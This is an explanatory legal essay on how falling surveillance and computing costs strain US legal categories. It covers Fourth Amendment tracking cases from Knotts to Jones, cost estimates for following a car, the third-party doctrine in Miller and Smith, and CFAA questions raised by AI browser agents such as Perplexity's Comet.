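# How legal categories fail when AI makes a capability cheap and pervasive

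## The legal rules and the technology involved

A legal category is a class of conduct or things that has legal consequences, such as a "search" or "access" to a computer. Judges and legislators settled many of these categories when the conduct they covered took labor, money and time. They seldom wrote that effort and expense into the rules because nobody needed to. Machines can now do some of the same things with very little of either. The resulting problems are clearest in two areas of US law, the constitutional limits on police surveillance and the rules on who may use someone else's computer. AI systems now read license plates for the police and use websites for shoppers.

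Detectives who follow a suspect's car covertly and around the clock need about five cars, because they have to cover every road the suspect might take. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the cost at $275 an hour, or $184,800 for twenty-eight days, nearly all of it agents' pay. Tracking the same car by GPS for the same period cost $240, made up of a $40 subscription and four hours of agents' time to install and remove the device. Both figures exclude equipment and the labor of interpreting the results.

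In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw Melisa Kyle's car change lanes without signaling and noticed its California plate. Before pulling the car over, the deputy looked up the plate in a database run by Flock, a company whose roadside cameras photograph passing cars and store the plate, place and time. The search returned a month of the car's travels, with more than fifty sightings in several states, according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*. No one had followed Kyle to collect these records, which the cameras make for every passing car.

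Fifty camera sightings of a car give a less complete record of its movements than constantly following it, but for years courts treated the two alike. Neither following a car on public roads nor looking up its recorded sightings was a search. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia observed that courts had almost uniformly reached this conclusion. A federal judge in Oklahoma departed from those rulings in Kyle's case in October 2026. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the next month a federal judge in Alabama declined to follow the Oklahoma ruling.

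### How a legal category works

A judge deciding whether police broke the rules on searches first asks whether what they did was a search. If it was, a set of requirements applies, and the police generally need a warrant. If it was not, the constitutional rules on searches let officers do the same thing to anyone, for any reason or none, as often as they like. The money and effort involved don't affect the classification. On the traditional view, a team following a car for a month is legally the same as one officer following it for an afternoon. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court remarked that its earlier cases suggested even four weeks of watching by a large team would be permissible.

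There are decent reasons for writing rules this way. People need to know in advance what they may do, and a rule that depended on effort would penalize the police for doing their jobs well.

But a legal rule can depend on cost without mentioning it. Under one such rule, watching a car on a public road is not a search. The usual reason is that drivers show their route to anyone who looks. That is true of a single glance, but over a month it is true only in the sense that anyone could have watched the whole time. Almost nobody would have, because it would have cost $184,800. The cost therefore gave drivers a good deal of protection that the rule did not. A police force that can afford only a few such operations a year will also tend to keep them for serious suspects.

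Bankston and Soltani take the underlying idea from the law professor Harry Surden, who argues that physical and technological barriers regulate conduct without any law behind them, and that they can vanish without any lawmaker deciding to remove them. Such barriers give people practical protection, which means they are safe from some conduct only because it is too costly to carry out often. When the price collapses, the words of the rule still fit the new conduct exactly, so the outcome can change even if judges apply the rule correctly.

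### Searches and warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, but it does not define a search. For decades the Supreme Court used a test based on property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), it held that a wiretap involving no physical trespass was not a search.

The Court abandoned that test in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded Katz passing gambling information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. The lower court found no violation because nothing had entered the booth. The justices reversed, writing that the Amendment "protects people, not places" and that a caller who shuts the door and pays the toll is entitled to assume that nobody is listening in.

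Later courts took their test from a separate opinion in the case by Justice John Marshall Harlan. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. A call from a closed booth meets the test, but Harlan wrote that a conversation in the open does not, and neither does anything a person leaves in plain view of outsiders. The government carries out a search when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The trespass test also survives because *Jones* restored it as a second way of establishing that a search occurred.

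Cost affects the second part of the test because what people reasonably expect depends partly on what usually happens, which in turn depends on what is affordable. Cheap tracking may violate an expectation that people formed when tracking was expensive, or it may become so common that the expectation fades. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, crediting Justice Samuel Alito with the point, acknowledged in *Jones* that the technologies that make tracking easy will also shape what society expects.

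Justice Hugo Black, the only dissenter in *Katz*, thought it was not the Court's role to update the text. He argued that eavesdropping was an old practice the framers knew about, and that they would have restricted it if they had meant to. Judges still raise versions of this objection. When the Supreme Court applied *Katz* to phone location records in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but objected to using *Katz* and would have decided the case on property grounds.

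A search has to be reasonable, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant first. A warrant is written permission from a judge or magistrate who has no part in the investigation. It must rest on probable cause, which means sworn facts that make it reasonably likely the search will turn up evidence. It must also satisfy particularity, which means it describes the place officers will search and the people or things they will seize, so that they cannot rummage at will.

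Both conditions require someone other than the officer to set the limits before the search begins. The agents in *Katz* had been careful. They listened only to Katz, and only during his short calls, and the Court thought that a magistrate could properly have approved the plan. It still reversed the conviction, because the agents had imposed the limits themselves. A surveillance budget is also a limit that the officer does not set, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

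*Chatrie* shows how the questions follow one another. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union obtained a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. The justices decided only that obtaining the data was a search. They left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had probable cause and enough particularity at each of its three steps.

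Even a defendant who wins on all of those points may gain nothing. The usual remedy is suppression, which bars prosecutors from using illegally obtained evidence at trial and can extend to whatever the illegal search led to. In Kyle's case, it covered the methamphetamine that the deputy found in the car after searching the database. But there is an exception for officers who relied in good faith on a warrant that turned out to be defective. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found a plain violation but admitted the evidence under this exception, and *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (NC Criminal Law, 2026) argues that the exception will almost certainly apply again. When it does, a ruling that the search was illegal mostly benefits people whom the police investigate later.

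### Access to computers

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. The main law governing companies and individuals who take information from other people's computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, which exempts lawfully authorized police investigations. The act, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and so obtain information from a "protected computer". Protected computers include any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce or communication, which covers nearly every computer on the internet. A basic first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage.

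The act also lets victims sue. In a typical civil claim, a company has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond it, thereby obtained information from a protected computer, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss covers the cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, along with revenue lost because service was interrupted. This threshold is one of the few places in the act where an amount matters, and it depends on the victim's losses, regardless of how much effort the intruder spent.

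Congress did not define "without authorization", but it did define exceeding authorized access, as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a license plate for money in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court sided with the sergeant, six to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off-limits to them. Misusing information that they were entitled to reach does not count. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research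 from the CFAA*.

Barrett's opinion for the Court left open what counts as a gate, as the ABA Journal notes in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. The law professor Orin Kerr had urged the Court to count only technological barriers. A Lawfare commentary reads one footnote as a hint that the test might rest on authentication, such as a password check.

This matters for terms of service, the conditions a website's owner sets for using the site. If breaking them counts as going through a closed gate, an owner can make a line of small print the basis for a federal crime. If only something like a password counts, the act does not bar machines from loading public pages. Either way, an owner can still sue for breach of contract if there is a contract.

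An older claim, trespass to chattels, does not depend on gates. It covers interference with someone else's movable property, such as a car or a server. Alito explains in his *Jones* opinion that the common law once protected an owner's dignity in having property left alone. Today the owner must show actual damage, and the tracker on Jones's Jeep had done none. A website owner therefore has no claim over a single visit by a program, which does the server no measurable harm, but may have one over a million visits.

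### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, logging in or buying, with little step-by-step direction. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows steps its author wrote beforehand, an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it can handle a web page that nobody prepared it for.

An AI agent in a web browser works in a loop. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, describes the Assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks it to buy something, such as printer paper, the software takes a screenshot of the browser on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, such as typing into the search box. The browser carries them out, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. Only the user's computer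 contacts the store's servers directly, which mattered a great deal in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a 2026 dispute over whether this access is the user's or Perplexity's.

By late 2026, agents of this kind could work inside a customer's password-protected account, search a store, choose among products and place the order, and the public could get one as a browser feature. They did not always choose well, and one of Amazon's complaints was that the Assistant might miss the best price or product. Still, a company can run as many copies of an agent as its computers can support, so it can shop in more places at once than a person can.

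The question is whether a legal category still gives results that its original reasons can support once a machine has made the conduct it covers cheap enough to do to everybody. If it doesn't, low cost may not be the cause, because other changes usually come with it. The database that found Kyle's car also held past records, covered people under no suspicion and worked without their noticing, and any of those might matter more than the cost. If cost is the cause, we should be able to predict which rules will cause problems and which will keep working as AI agents take over more of the reading, copying, asking and buying that people used to do by hand.

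## Location tracking and the protection that high cost gave

Court files in the United States are mostly open to the public, and many contain social security numbers or details of people's finances. When the files were on paper, this caused little trouble because anyone who wanted such details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files, and read through hundreds or thousands of pages. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden 2007) uses the files as an example of practical protection. That protection disappeared when courts put searchable files on public websites, even though the documents were legally no more public than before.

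### Surden, practical obscurity and Kerr

Surden calls an expense like this a latent structural constraint. Explicit structural constraints, such as fences and encryption, are built to keep people out. Latent ones are a side effect of the technology of the time. For example, paper files helped hide social security numbers, though nobody designed them to do that.

Surden explains why lawmakers should care about such expenses by borrowing from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal theorist who defined one person's right by what other people must refrain from doing. A homeowner has a right against trespass because everyone else has a duty to stay off the land. If what matters is that people refrain, an expense that reliably makes them refrain has much the same effect as a law, and the people it shields have something like a right. Surden calls this a structural privacy right. A new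 technology that removes the expense causes a "rights-shift", which Surden compares to the repeal of a privacy statute.

High cost also restrains people differently from law. A speed limit deters drivers by threatening a fine, and many speed anyway, but a car that cannot go faster than 100 miles an hour needs no police to enforce that limit. Surden argues that privacy resting on such barriers is similarly strong while they last, but tends to vanish abruptly when something lowers the cost. He therefore advises lawmakers to examine a technology before it spreads and ask which cost it lowers, what unwanted conduct that cost was preventing, and what else could prevent it. Because high cost stops useful conduct along with the harmful kind, he would have them restrict only what they know to be undesirable rather than simply rebuild the old barrier.

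The Supreme Court had already protected this sort of privacy in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask for the FBI's rap sheet on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions, most of which are public in some courthouse or police station. The Court still held that releasing the sheet would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. It saw a vast difference between records that someone might find after a diligent search around the country and a computerized summary in one place, and it called the privacy of scattered records "practical obscurity".

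In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers may watch people in public, but they need probable cause to make an arrest and ordinarily a warrant to search a home. Inventions such as the flashlight, the telephone and the car then change how much power these rules give the police. Kerr argues that judges respond by tightening or loosening the rules until police power is roughly back where it was, and calls this equilibrium-adjustment.

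The loosening matters to the theory because if judges only ever adjusted toward privacy, a preference for privacy would explain the cases just as well. Kerr's main example is the car. Before cars, people moving contraband had to carry it or load it on a wagon, slowly and in view. In the 1920s bootleggers could lock liquor in a car that looked like any other and drive off at the speed of a train. Several courts wrote openly that Prohibition would be unenforceable if police needed a warrant to search every car, and in *Carroll v. United States* (1925) the Supreme Court let officers with probable cause search a car without one. The Court later justified the rule on the grounds that governments regulate cars heavily and that cars can drive away. Kerr finds both reasons weak and thinks the wish to restore police power explains the rule better.

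Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the old balance, not that they succeed. His theory isn't meant to explain all of search law, and the rules on remedies, for instance, have changed for other reasons. Kerr also points out that judges don't try to restore the balance in every field of law. Trains, telephones and the internet tied the states' economies together and so expanded the federal government's power to regulate commerce between them, and courts have treated that as a reason for the balance to change. So a fall in cost that leads judges to adjust search law may not lead them to adjust the law in another field. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr still defends the theory in a recent book, *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, and traces the judges' approach to the late nineteenth century.

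These ideas overlap, but they would help a driver in different ways if the police could suddenly track the driver for almost nothing. Surden's argument is addressed to lawmakers and covers any conduct that expense used to prevent. It implies that the driver may have lost something valuable, but leaves open whether it was worth protecting. Practical obscurity, as the Supreme Court used it in 1989, would support the driver's claim that a month of compiled movements is more private than any one of them. But that case concerned what the government must disclose to outsiders, and the ruling did not stop the FBI from compiling rap sheets for its own use. Kerr's theory predicts that a court will side with the driver, but only because the police gained power. If the technology had helped drivers escape, the theory would predict the opposite.

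### From the beeper to the GPS tracker

The Court first dealt with electronic tracking on public roads in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). 3M had told Minnesota investigators that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals useful for making drugs. When officers learned that Armstrong was buying similar chemicals from another supplier, they got the supplier's consent to hide a beeper, a small battery-powered radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform. Armstrong bought the drum and took it to an associate, who drove it into Wisconsin while officers followed by eye and by radio. When the driver began evasive maneuvers, the officers gave up the visual chase, and at about the same time they lost the signal. About an hour later, a helicopter picked up the signal again, coming from near a secluded cabin that belonged to Leroy Knotts. Officers watched the cabin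 intermittently for three days, then got a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

The justices all agreed that the police had not carried out a search. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, reasoned that the driver had conveyed his route to anyone who wanted to look, and that a police car following at a distance could have seen everything the beeper revealed. But the officers had tried to follow him and failed. Rehnquist was comparing the beeper with a perfect pursuit, without taking into account the expense of such a pursuit.

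Knotts's lawyer warned that the rule would let police watch any citizen around the clock without a judge knowing. Rehnquist replied that there was little sign of abuse, and that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever came about, there would be time enough to decide whether different principles applied. The Court therefore accepted the rule partly on the understanding that police were not tracking people on a large scale. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the result, thought Rehnquist had been careless in writing that nothing in the Fourth Amendment stopped police from improving their natural senses with the technology used in the case. Stevens pointed out that *Katz*, the telephone-booth case, had held to the contrary.

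The Court set a limit a year later in *United States v. Karo* (1984). Federal drug agents learned that several men had ordered fifty gallons of ether from an informant to extract cocaine from imported clothing. The agents swapped in their own can with a beeper inside and traced it through a series of houses and storage lockers. The Court held that putting the beeper in the can was not a search, because the informant had consented and the can itself conveyed no private information. But monitoring the beeper inside a private house was a search, because without it an agent would have had to go in to learn that the can was there. The defendants still lost because the agents had enough other evidence to support their warrant.

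Kerr reads *Knotts* and *Karo* as a clear pair of adjustments that left the police able to do with beepers roughly what they could do without them. That seems right, but cost doesn't explain why the Court treated the two cases differently, since a beeper is as cheap to use in a home as on a highway. The Court relied on the long-standing protection of the home.

GPS trackers brought back the question that Rehnquist had postponed. In *United States v. Garcia* (2007), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the use of one on the car of a methamphetamine suspect. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the beeper rule still applied when police tracked one suspect's car. He added that the new devices made wholesale surveillance possible, which had previously been too expensive, and he declined to hold in advance that tracking everybody would be just "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million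 police officers". The appeals court in Washington went further in 2010, holding in *United States v. Maynard* that a month of GPS tracking of a single car was a search.

*Maynard* became *United States v. Jones* (2012) when it reached the Supreme Court. Antoine Jones ran a nightclub in Washington, and a task force of federal agents and local police suspected him of trafficking cocaine. They obtained a warrant to put a tracker on a Jeep registered to his wife. The warrant required them to install it within ten days in the District of Columbia, but agents installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. Over the next twenty-eight days it produced more than 2,000 pages of location data, and agents had to go back once to change its battery. Bankston and Soltani recount that at oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts asked the government's lawyer whether the police could put trackers on the justices'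 own cars for a month without that being a search.

All nine justices ruled against the government, but for different reasons. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of them that the agents conducted a search when they physically intruded on Jones's property to get information. Under that reasoning, the length and price of the tracking are irrelevant, because a tracker that stays on a car for an hour involves the same trespass as one that stays on for a year.

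Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, focused on the agents' recording of every movement of a car for four weeks, and considered the trespass irrelevant. Scalia had supposed that a constable could have done something similar in the eighteenth century by hiding in a suspect's coach, which Alito found implausible. In the years before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation would have justified it. People had therefore come to expect that the police wouldn't do it. Alito concluded that short tracking on public streets was acceptable but that long tracking was a search in investigations of most offenses. He did not say exactly when tracking became a search,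 only that four weeks was long enough.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion, which gave it a majority, but also wrote separately to agree with Alito about long-term tracking. Five justices were therefore prepared to call a month of GPS tracking a search even without a trespass, though this was not part of the holding. Their conclusion rested on the cost of following people, but neither Alito's opinion nor Sotomayor's gave a figure for it.

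### What it costs to follow someone for a month

Bankston and Soltani set out to supply the figures. Soltani explains in *The Cost of Surveillance* that the project began with a congressional hearing at which Representative Trey Gowdy asked how GPS tracking differed from following someone on the street.

Bankston and Soltani base their estimates on an FBI agent of average experience, whose salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours come to about $131,000 a year, or about $50 an hour for an average fifty-hour week. They assume that a suspect's car moves a quarter of the time at thirty-five miles an hour, which adds about $5 an hour for each pursuing car at the federal tax allowance for mileage. Five cars with one agent each therefore cost $275 an hour. With a beeper, the team needs only one car and two agents, at $105 an hour, plus $200 for two agents to spend an hour installing the beeper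 and another removing it. A cell-site simulator, which imitates a phone tower to identify nearby phones, also needs a car and two agents but no installation. For phone tracking, Bankston and Soltani use the prices that carriers charged police in 2009.

| Method, for 28 days | Estimated cost | How many times cheaper than five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $184,800 | 1 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $168,000 | 1.1 |
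| Beeper and one car | $70,760 | 2.6 |
| Cell-site simulator and one car | $70,560 | 2.6 |
| Phone tracking through T-Mobile | $2,800 | 66 |
| Phone tracking through AT&T | $800 | 231 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | 770 |
| Phone tracking through Sprint | $30 | 6,160 |

Every tracking method that needs agents on duty throughout costs tens of thousands of dollars, while the others cost a few thousand at most. The beeper was a smaller advance than it may have seemed in 1983, because someone still had to drive after it. It costs $200 more than following a suspect openly in one car, and saves money only by replacing a covert team of five.

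Some of the assumptions are open to dispute, but changing them makes little difference. For instance, the estimate assumes two agents in the car when one car follows a suspect, but only one agent per car when five do. With two agents in each car, the five-car operation would cost $352,800. The beeper would then be about five times cheaper than that operation, instead of 2.6 times, and GPS would be 1,470 times cheaper.

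After *Jones*, the FBI said it had to turn off about 3,000 GPS trackers or get warrants for them. The estimates imply that covertly following that many people would take 15,000 agents working around the clock, more than the 13,785 the Bureau had. If agents worked fifty-hour weeks, it would take about 50,000.

### The ten-times rule

Bankston and Soltani use these numbers to derive a rule of thumb for courts, that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they offer the rule as a supplement to the usual test. One advantage is that the rule depends on costs, which can be looked up, rather than on what people believe about the police. Kerr had objected to Alito's reasoning on the ground that hardly anyone knows how often the police use a given technique, so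 public expectations about it are mostly guesses.

The rule fits the tracking cases well. Tracking someone with a beeper is 2.6 times cheaper than following them with five cars, so using a beeper on the road is not a search, as *Knotts* held. GPS is 295 times cheaper than a beeper, so using it for a month is a search, as five justices thought in *Jones*. Under the rule, using a cell-site simulator is not a search either, which may surprise people who find a fake phone tower more alarming than a beeper. A simulator collects information about every phone nearby, including those of people nobody suspects, and the cost of following one person doesn't reflect that.

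Duration matters too. On these figures a GPS tracker costs $240 whether it runs for an hour or a month, while the cost of a beeper goes up by $105 an hour. GPS becomes ten times cheaper only after about twenty-one hours, so tracking someone for a weekend would be a search but tracking them for an afternoon would not. Alito also wanted to treat short and long tracking differently. Here the distinction follows from the costs, though the line is much stricter than a limit of anything like four weeks. Bankston and Soltani go too far when they conclude that phone tracking is a search for any length of time. AT&T charged $100 to start and $25 a day, so an hour of tracking cost $125, which is less than half the $275 cost of following someone with five cars.

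The cost rule fails with a thermal imager. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), as Kerr recounts it, agents suspected a man of growing marijuana at home under hot lamps. From the street, they used a device that measures surface heat and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. Scalia's opinion for the Court called this a search because the agents had learned something about the inside of a home that would otherwise have required entering it. But two agents could enter a house in an hour for about $100, and an hour outside with an imager would cost the same, leaving aside the price of the imager, so the ratio is about one. The warrant requirement kept the police out of Kyllo's garage, and comparing costs does not show when a device has got around a legal barrier.

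Bankston and Soltani limit their proposal to location tracking, and they note that beepers and cell-site simulators can still violate the Fourth Amendment when they reveal something inside a private space. So a technique that passes their test may still be a search for another reason. The limit makes their rule more defensible, but it also means cost explains only some of what the courts protect.

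In *Kyllo*, Scalia limited the holding to technology that is "not in general public use", so the police might be free to use thermal imagers if they became cheap enough for every hardware store to sell them. Low cost was a reason for Alito to extend protection in *Jones*, but under this clause it could become a reason to withdraw it. The clause also fits poorly with Kerr's theory, because a court that wanted to restore the old balance would have no reason to care how many other people owned the device.

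It is also hard to decide what to compare a new technique with. If GPS were compared with the cost of following a carriage in 1791, nearly everything would be a search. *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (Kerr, 2012), as quoted by Bankston and Soltani, explains that courts may look back to any point before the technology changed. Bankston and Soltani choose the previous generation of technology, which for GPS means beepers. But this choice can miss gradual change. If one device made tracking five times cheaper, and a later one made it five times cheaper again, neither would trigger the rule, even though tracking would cost a twenty-fifth of what it used to. By their figures, Sprint's phone tracking is eight times cheaper than GPS, so measured against GPS alone it would not be a search. They avoid this by putting GPS and phones in the same generation, which is sensible, but a judge with a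 harder case would have to decide where one generation ends and the next begins.

Bankston and Soltani leave out the labor of reading the data, which favors GPS in their comparison. Agents who follow a suspect in person see where he goes as they work, while somebody has to read a tracker's output afterwards. Including that labor doesn't change the result for *Jones*. At $50 an hour, an agent could spend about 137 hours on the data, or around four minutes on each of the 2,000 pages, before GPS stopped being ten times cheaper than a beeper. For an agency tracking thousands of people at once, though, reading would be the main expense. Cheap collection did not make surveillance of the whole population cheap as long as people had to do the reading.

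### The argument in steps

Surden, Alito, and Bankston and Soltani are all making roughly the same argument, which can be applied outside location tracking. For public roads it goes like this:

1. Courts could accept a rule that let the police watch anyone on a public road because the police seldom watched anyone for long.
2. They seldom did so because it was expensive.
3. Technology removed most of the expense.
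4. The same rule now lets the police follow everyone all the time, and the reasons that courts gave for the rule do not justify that.

If all of this is true, either the rule has to change or some other protection has to replace the one that high cost provided.

There is good evidence that courts accepted the rule because watching was rare. Rehnquist came close to saying so in *Knotts* when he left dragnet surveillance for a later case. The cost table supports the claim that technology removed the expense. It is harder to establish that long surveillance was rare because of the expense. Alito assumed it was, and the number of agents the FBI would have needed makes this very plausible. But long surveillance may also have been rare because suspects might notice a covert team and because most people are of no interest to the police. The numbers do show that the police could not have followed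 3,000 people at once even if they had wanted to. Whether cost is also the best explanation in fields other than tracking is a separate question.

People are most likely to reject the last step, because it depends on the reasons for the rule. If the reason was that a driver on a public road has no privacy to lose, the rule applies to a thousand trips as well as to one, and following everybody is permissible, however unpleasant. But if the rule assumed that drivers accept the ordinary risk of somebody noticing them, it stops applying when a machine records everything. Rehnquist's opinion in *Knotts* contains some of both reasons. He wrote that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in moving from one place to another, but he also reserved judgment on dragnet surveillance, which he would have had no reason to do if the first statement settled the question.

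*Knotts* also contains the best-known objection to this argument. Part of Knotts's complaint seemed to be that the beeper made the police better at detecting crime, and Rehnquist answered that the Court had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". Police forces adopt radios, computers and fingerprint databases to do the same work with fewer people, and it would be perverse if a method became illegal because it worked well. The objection is particularly strong against a numerical rule. A computer finds a matching fingerprint for far less than a tenth of what it costs a clerk with a card index, and few people would say that this alone makes it a search.

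Bankston and Soltani reply that they object to radical increases in police power without new legal limits to prevent abuse, not to efficiency itself. They quote the Court's stated aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. In response to Posner's remark, they argue that mass tracking raises a constitutional problem precisely because it is an efficient alternative to hiring ten million officers, which was never possible. This is a good answer where the new method does something that was never feasible at scale, such as following 3,000 cars, but it is weaker where the old method was already common, as when clerks searched fingerprint cards. The ratio of costs alone can't distinguish these two situations.

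Even if the argument succeeds, requiring a warrant doesn't restore the protection that high cost gave. Surden warns that a law may protect people less well than the expense it replaces. Getting a warrant takes hours of an officer's time, whereas following a suspect by car took $184,800 of a team's time. The warrant requirement does restrict tracking to people against whom there is probable cause, which expense never did. But an agency with 3,000 warrants can track 3,000 people, which no agency could have done with cars. Drivers under no suspicion may be better protected than before, while suspects in minor cases, whom the police would never have spent the money to follow, may be less protected.

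Timing is also a problem. Kerr argues that courts should generally wait until a technology has settled before making rules for it, since early rulings are likely to be mistaken. The Court waited twenty-nine years between *Knotts* and *Jones*. In that time the saving from electronic tracking grew from a factor of 2.6 to several hundred, and the FBI came to have 3,000 trackers in use. When the Court did act, its majority relied on the physical attachment of a device to a car, which the cheapest method in the table doesn't require. After the Court ruled in his favor, Jones faced a new trial, and prosecutors turned to his phone company's records of which towers his phone had used. The Court did not rule on such records until *Carpenter v. United States*, in 2018.

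## The third-party doctrine and records held by companies

Prosecutors thought they could get Jones's phone records without a warrant because of the third-party doctrine, under which a person has no Fourth Amendment claim over information voluntarily given to someone else. On this view, the police do not search a customer when they get records from the phone company. They can use records the company already keeps instead of attaching a tracker or sending a team to follow the customer.

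The third-party doctrine grew out of cases about informers. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the Supreme Court held that a suspect who confides in an associate takes the risk that the associate will repeat the conversation to the police or is wearing a hidden transmitter. Later in the 1970s, the Court extended this reasoning to information people share with companies.

### Miller and Smith

In January 1973 a fire broke out in a Georgia warehouse that Mitch Miller was renting, and firefighters found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Two weeks later federal agents served subpoenas on the presidents of Miller's two banks, demanding all his account records since the previous October. A subpoena, which is an order to produce evidence, does not require probable cause. The banks showed the agents his checks, deposit slips and statements, and did not tell Miller about the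 subpoenas.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Court held, seven to two, that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that checks are instruments for doing business, not confidential communications. He reasoned that Miller had voluntarily given the banks the information in the records, and that bank employees saw it in the ordinary course of their work. A depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass the information on, even if the depositor trusted the bank to use it for a limited purpose. It made no difference to Powell that the banks kept copies partly because the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to.

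Justice William Brennan dissented, drawing on a California decision that had reached the opposite result two years earlier. The California judges thought that nobody could take part in modern economic life without a bank account, so giving information to a bank was hardly a free choice, and that a person's bank records amounted to a running biography. Justice Thurgood Marshall also dissented, because he thought the record-keeping law was itself unconstitutional.

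*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) arose from the robbery of a Baltimore woman, Patricia McDonough, who then began receiving threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. On one call he told her to step onto her porch, and she saw the car she had described to the police driving slowly past. Officers later spotted the car nearby and traced its plate to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant, they asked the phone company to install a pen register on Smith's line, which would record the numbers he dialed. That same day it recorded a call to McDonough.

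The Court held 5–3 that this was not a search. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that phone users know the company receives the numbers they dial, since it has to connect the calls and lists long-distance numbers on their bills. In earlier days Smith would have read the number out to an operator, and Blackmun did not think that replacing operators with switches should change the result. Smith objected that phone companies usually kept no record of local calls. Blackmun answered that the company could have kept one, and that constitutional protection should not vary with a company's billing practices.

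Justice Potter Stewart replied in dissent that a list of the numbers a person calls can easily reveal intimate details of that person's life. Marshall disputed the reasoning about risk. He argued that people who tell a company something for one purpose do not thereby agree that everyone may have it, and that it makes little sense to say they accept a risk they can avoid only by giving up the telephone.

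### How much the doctrine assumed

Both cases involved one suspect and a small amount of information. The agents in *Miller* got less than four months of paper records from two banks, at a time when people paid for most small purchases in cash, which left no record at a bank. In *Smith* the record existed only because the police asked for it, since logging local calls cost the phone company money and brought in no revenue. A pen register did not record conversations or show whether anyone had picked up.

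It is harder to prove that the justices accepted the rule *because* records were few and thin. Neither *Miller* nor *Smith* contains a reservation like the one about dragnet surveillance in *Knotts*, and the reason Powell and Blackmun gave, that a person who shares information accepts the risk that it will be passed to the government, applies equally to one record or a million. The best evidence is a separate opinion Powell wrote two years before *Miller*, in a case that upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. He warned that financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that at some point government intrusion into them would violate legitimate expectations of privacy. Blackmun joined that opinion. So the justices who wrote *Miller* and *Smith* had both accepted that quantity could matter, though they did not write this into the rule.

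### Congress and email

Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. Federal agencies must normally notify customers before obtaining their bank records, and customers can then ask a court to block the request. But the act does not apply to state or local police, it exempts grand jury subpoenas from most of its requirements, and it does not let courts exclude evidence obtained in violation of it. It would not have helped Miller, because the agents in his case used grand jury subpoenas.

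The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 responded to *Smith* by requiring a court order for a pen register. The order is easy to get, because the judge must issue it once a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an investigation. The act also covered email. Investigators needed a warrant to read messages that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but a subpoena or a lesser court order was enough for older ones. Storage was expensive in 1986, and mail left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Once storage became cheap, people kept years of correspondence there, and the 180-day rule let investigators read most of it without a warrant. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove the rule, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Legislators, like judges, can therefore base a rule on current costs without noticing, and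 they may take longer to correct it.

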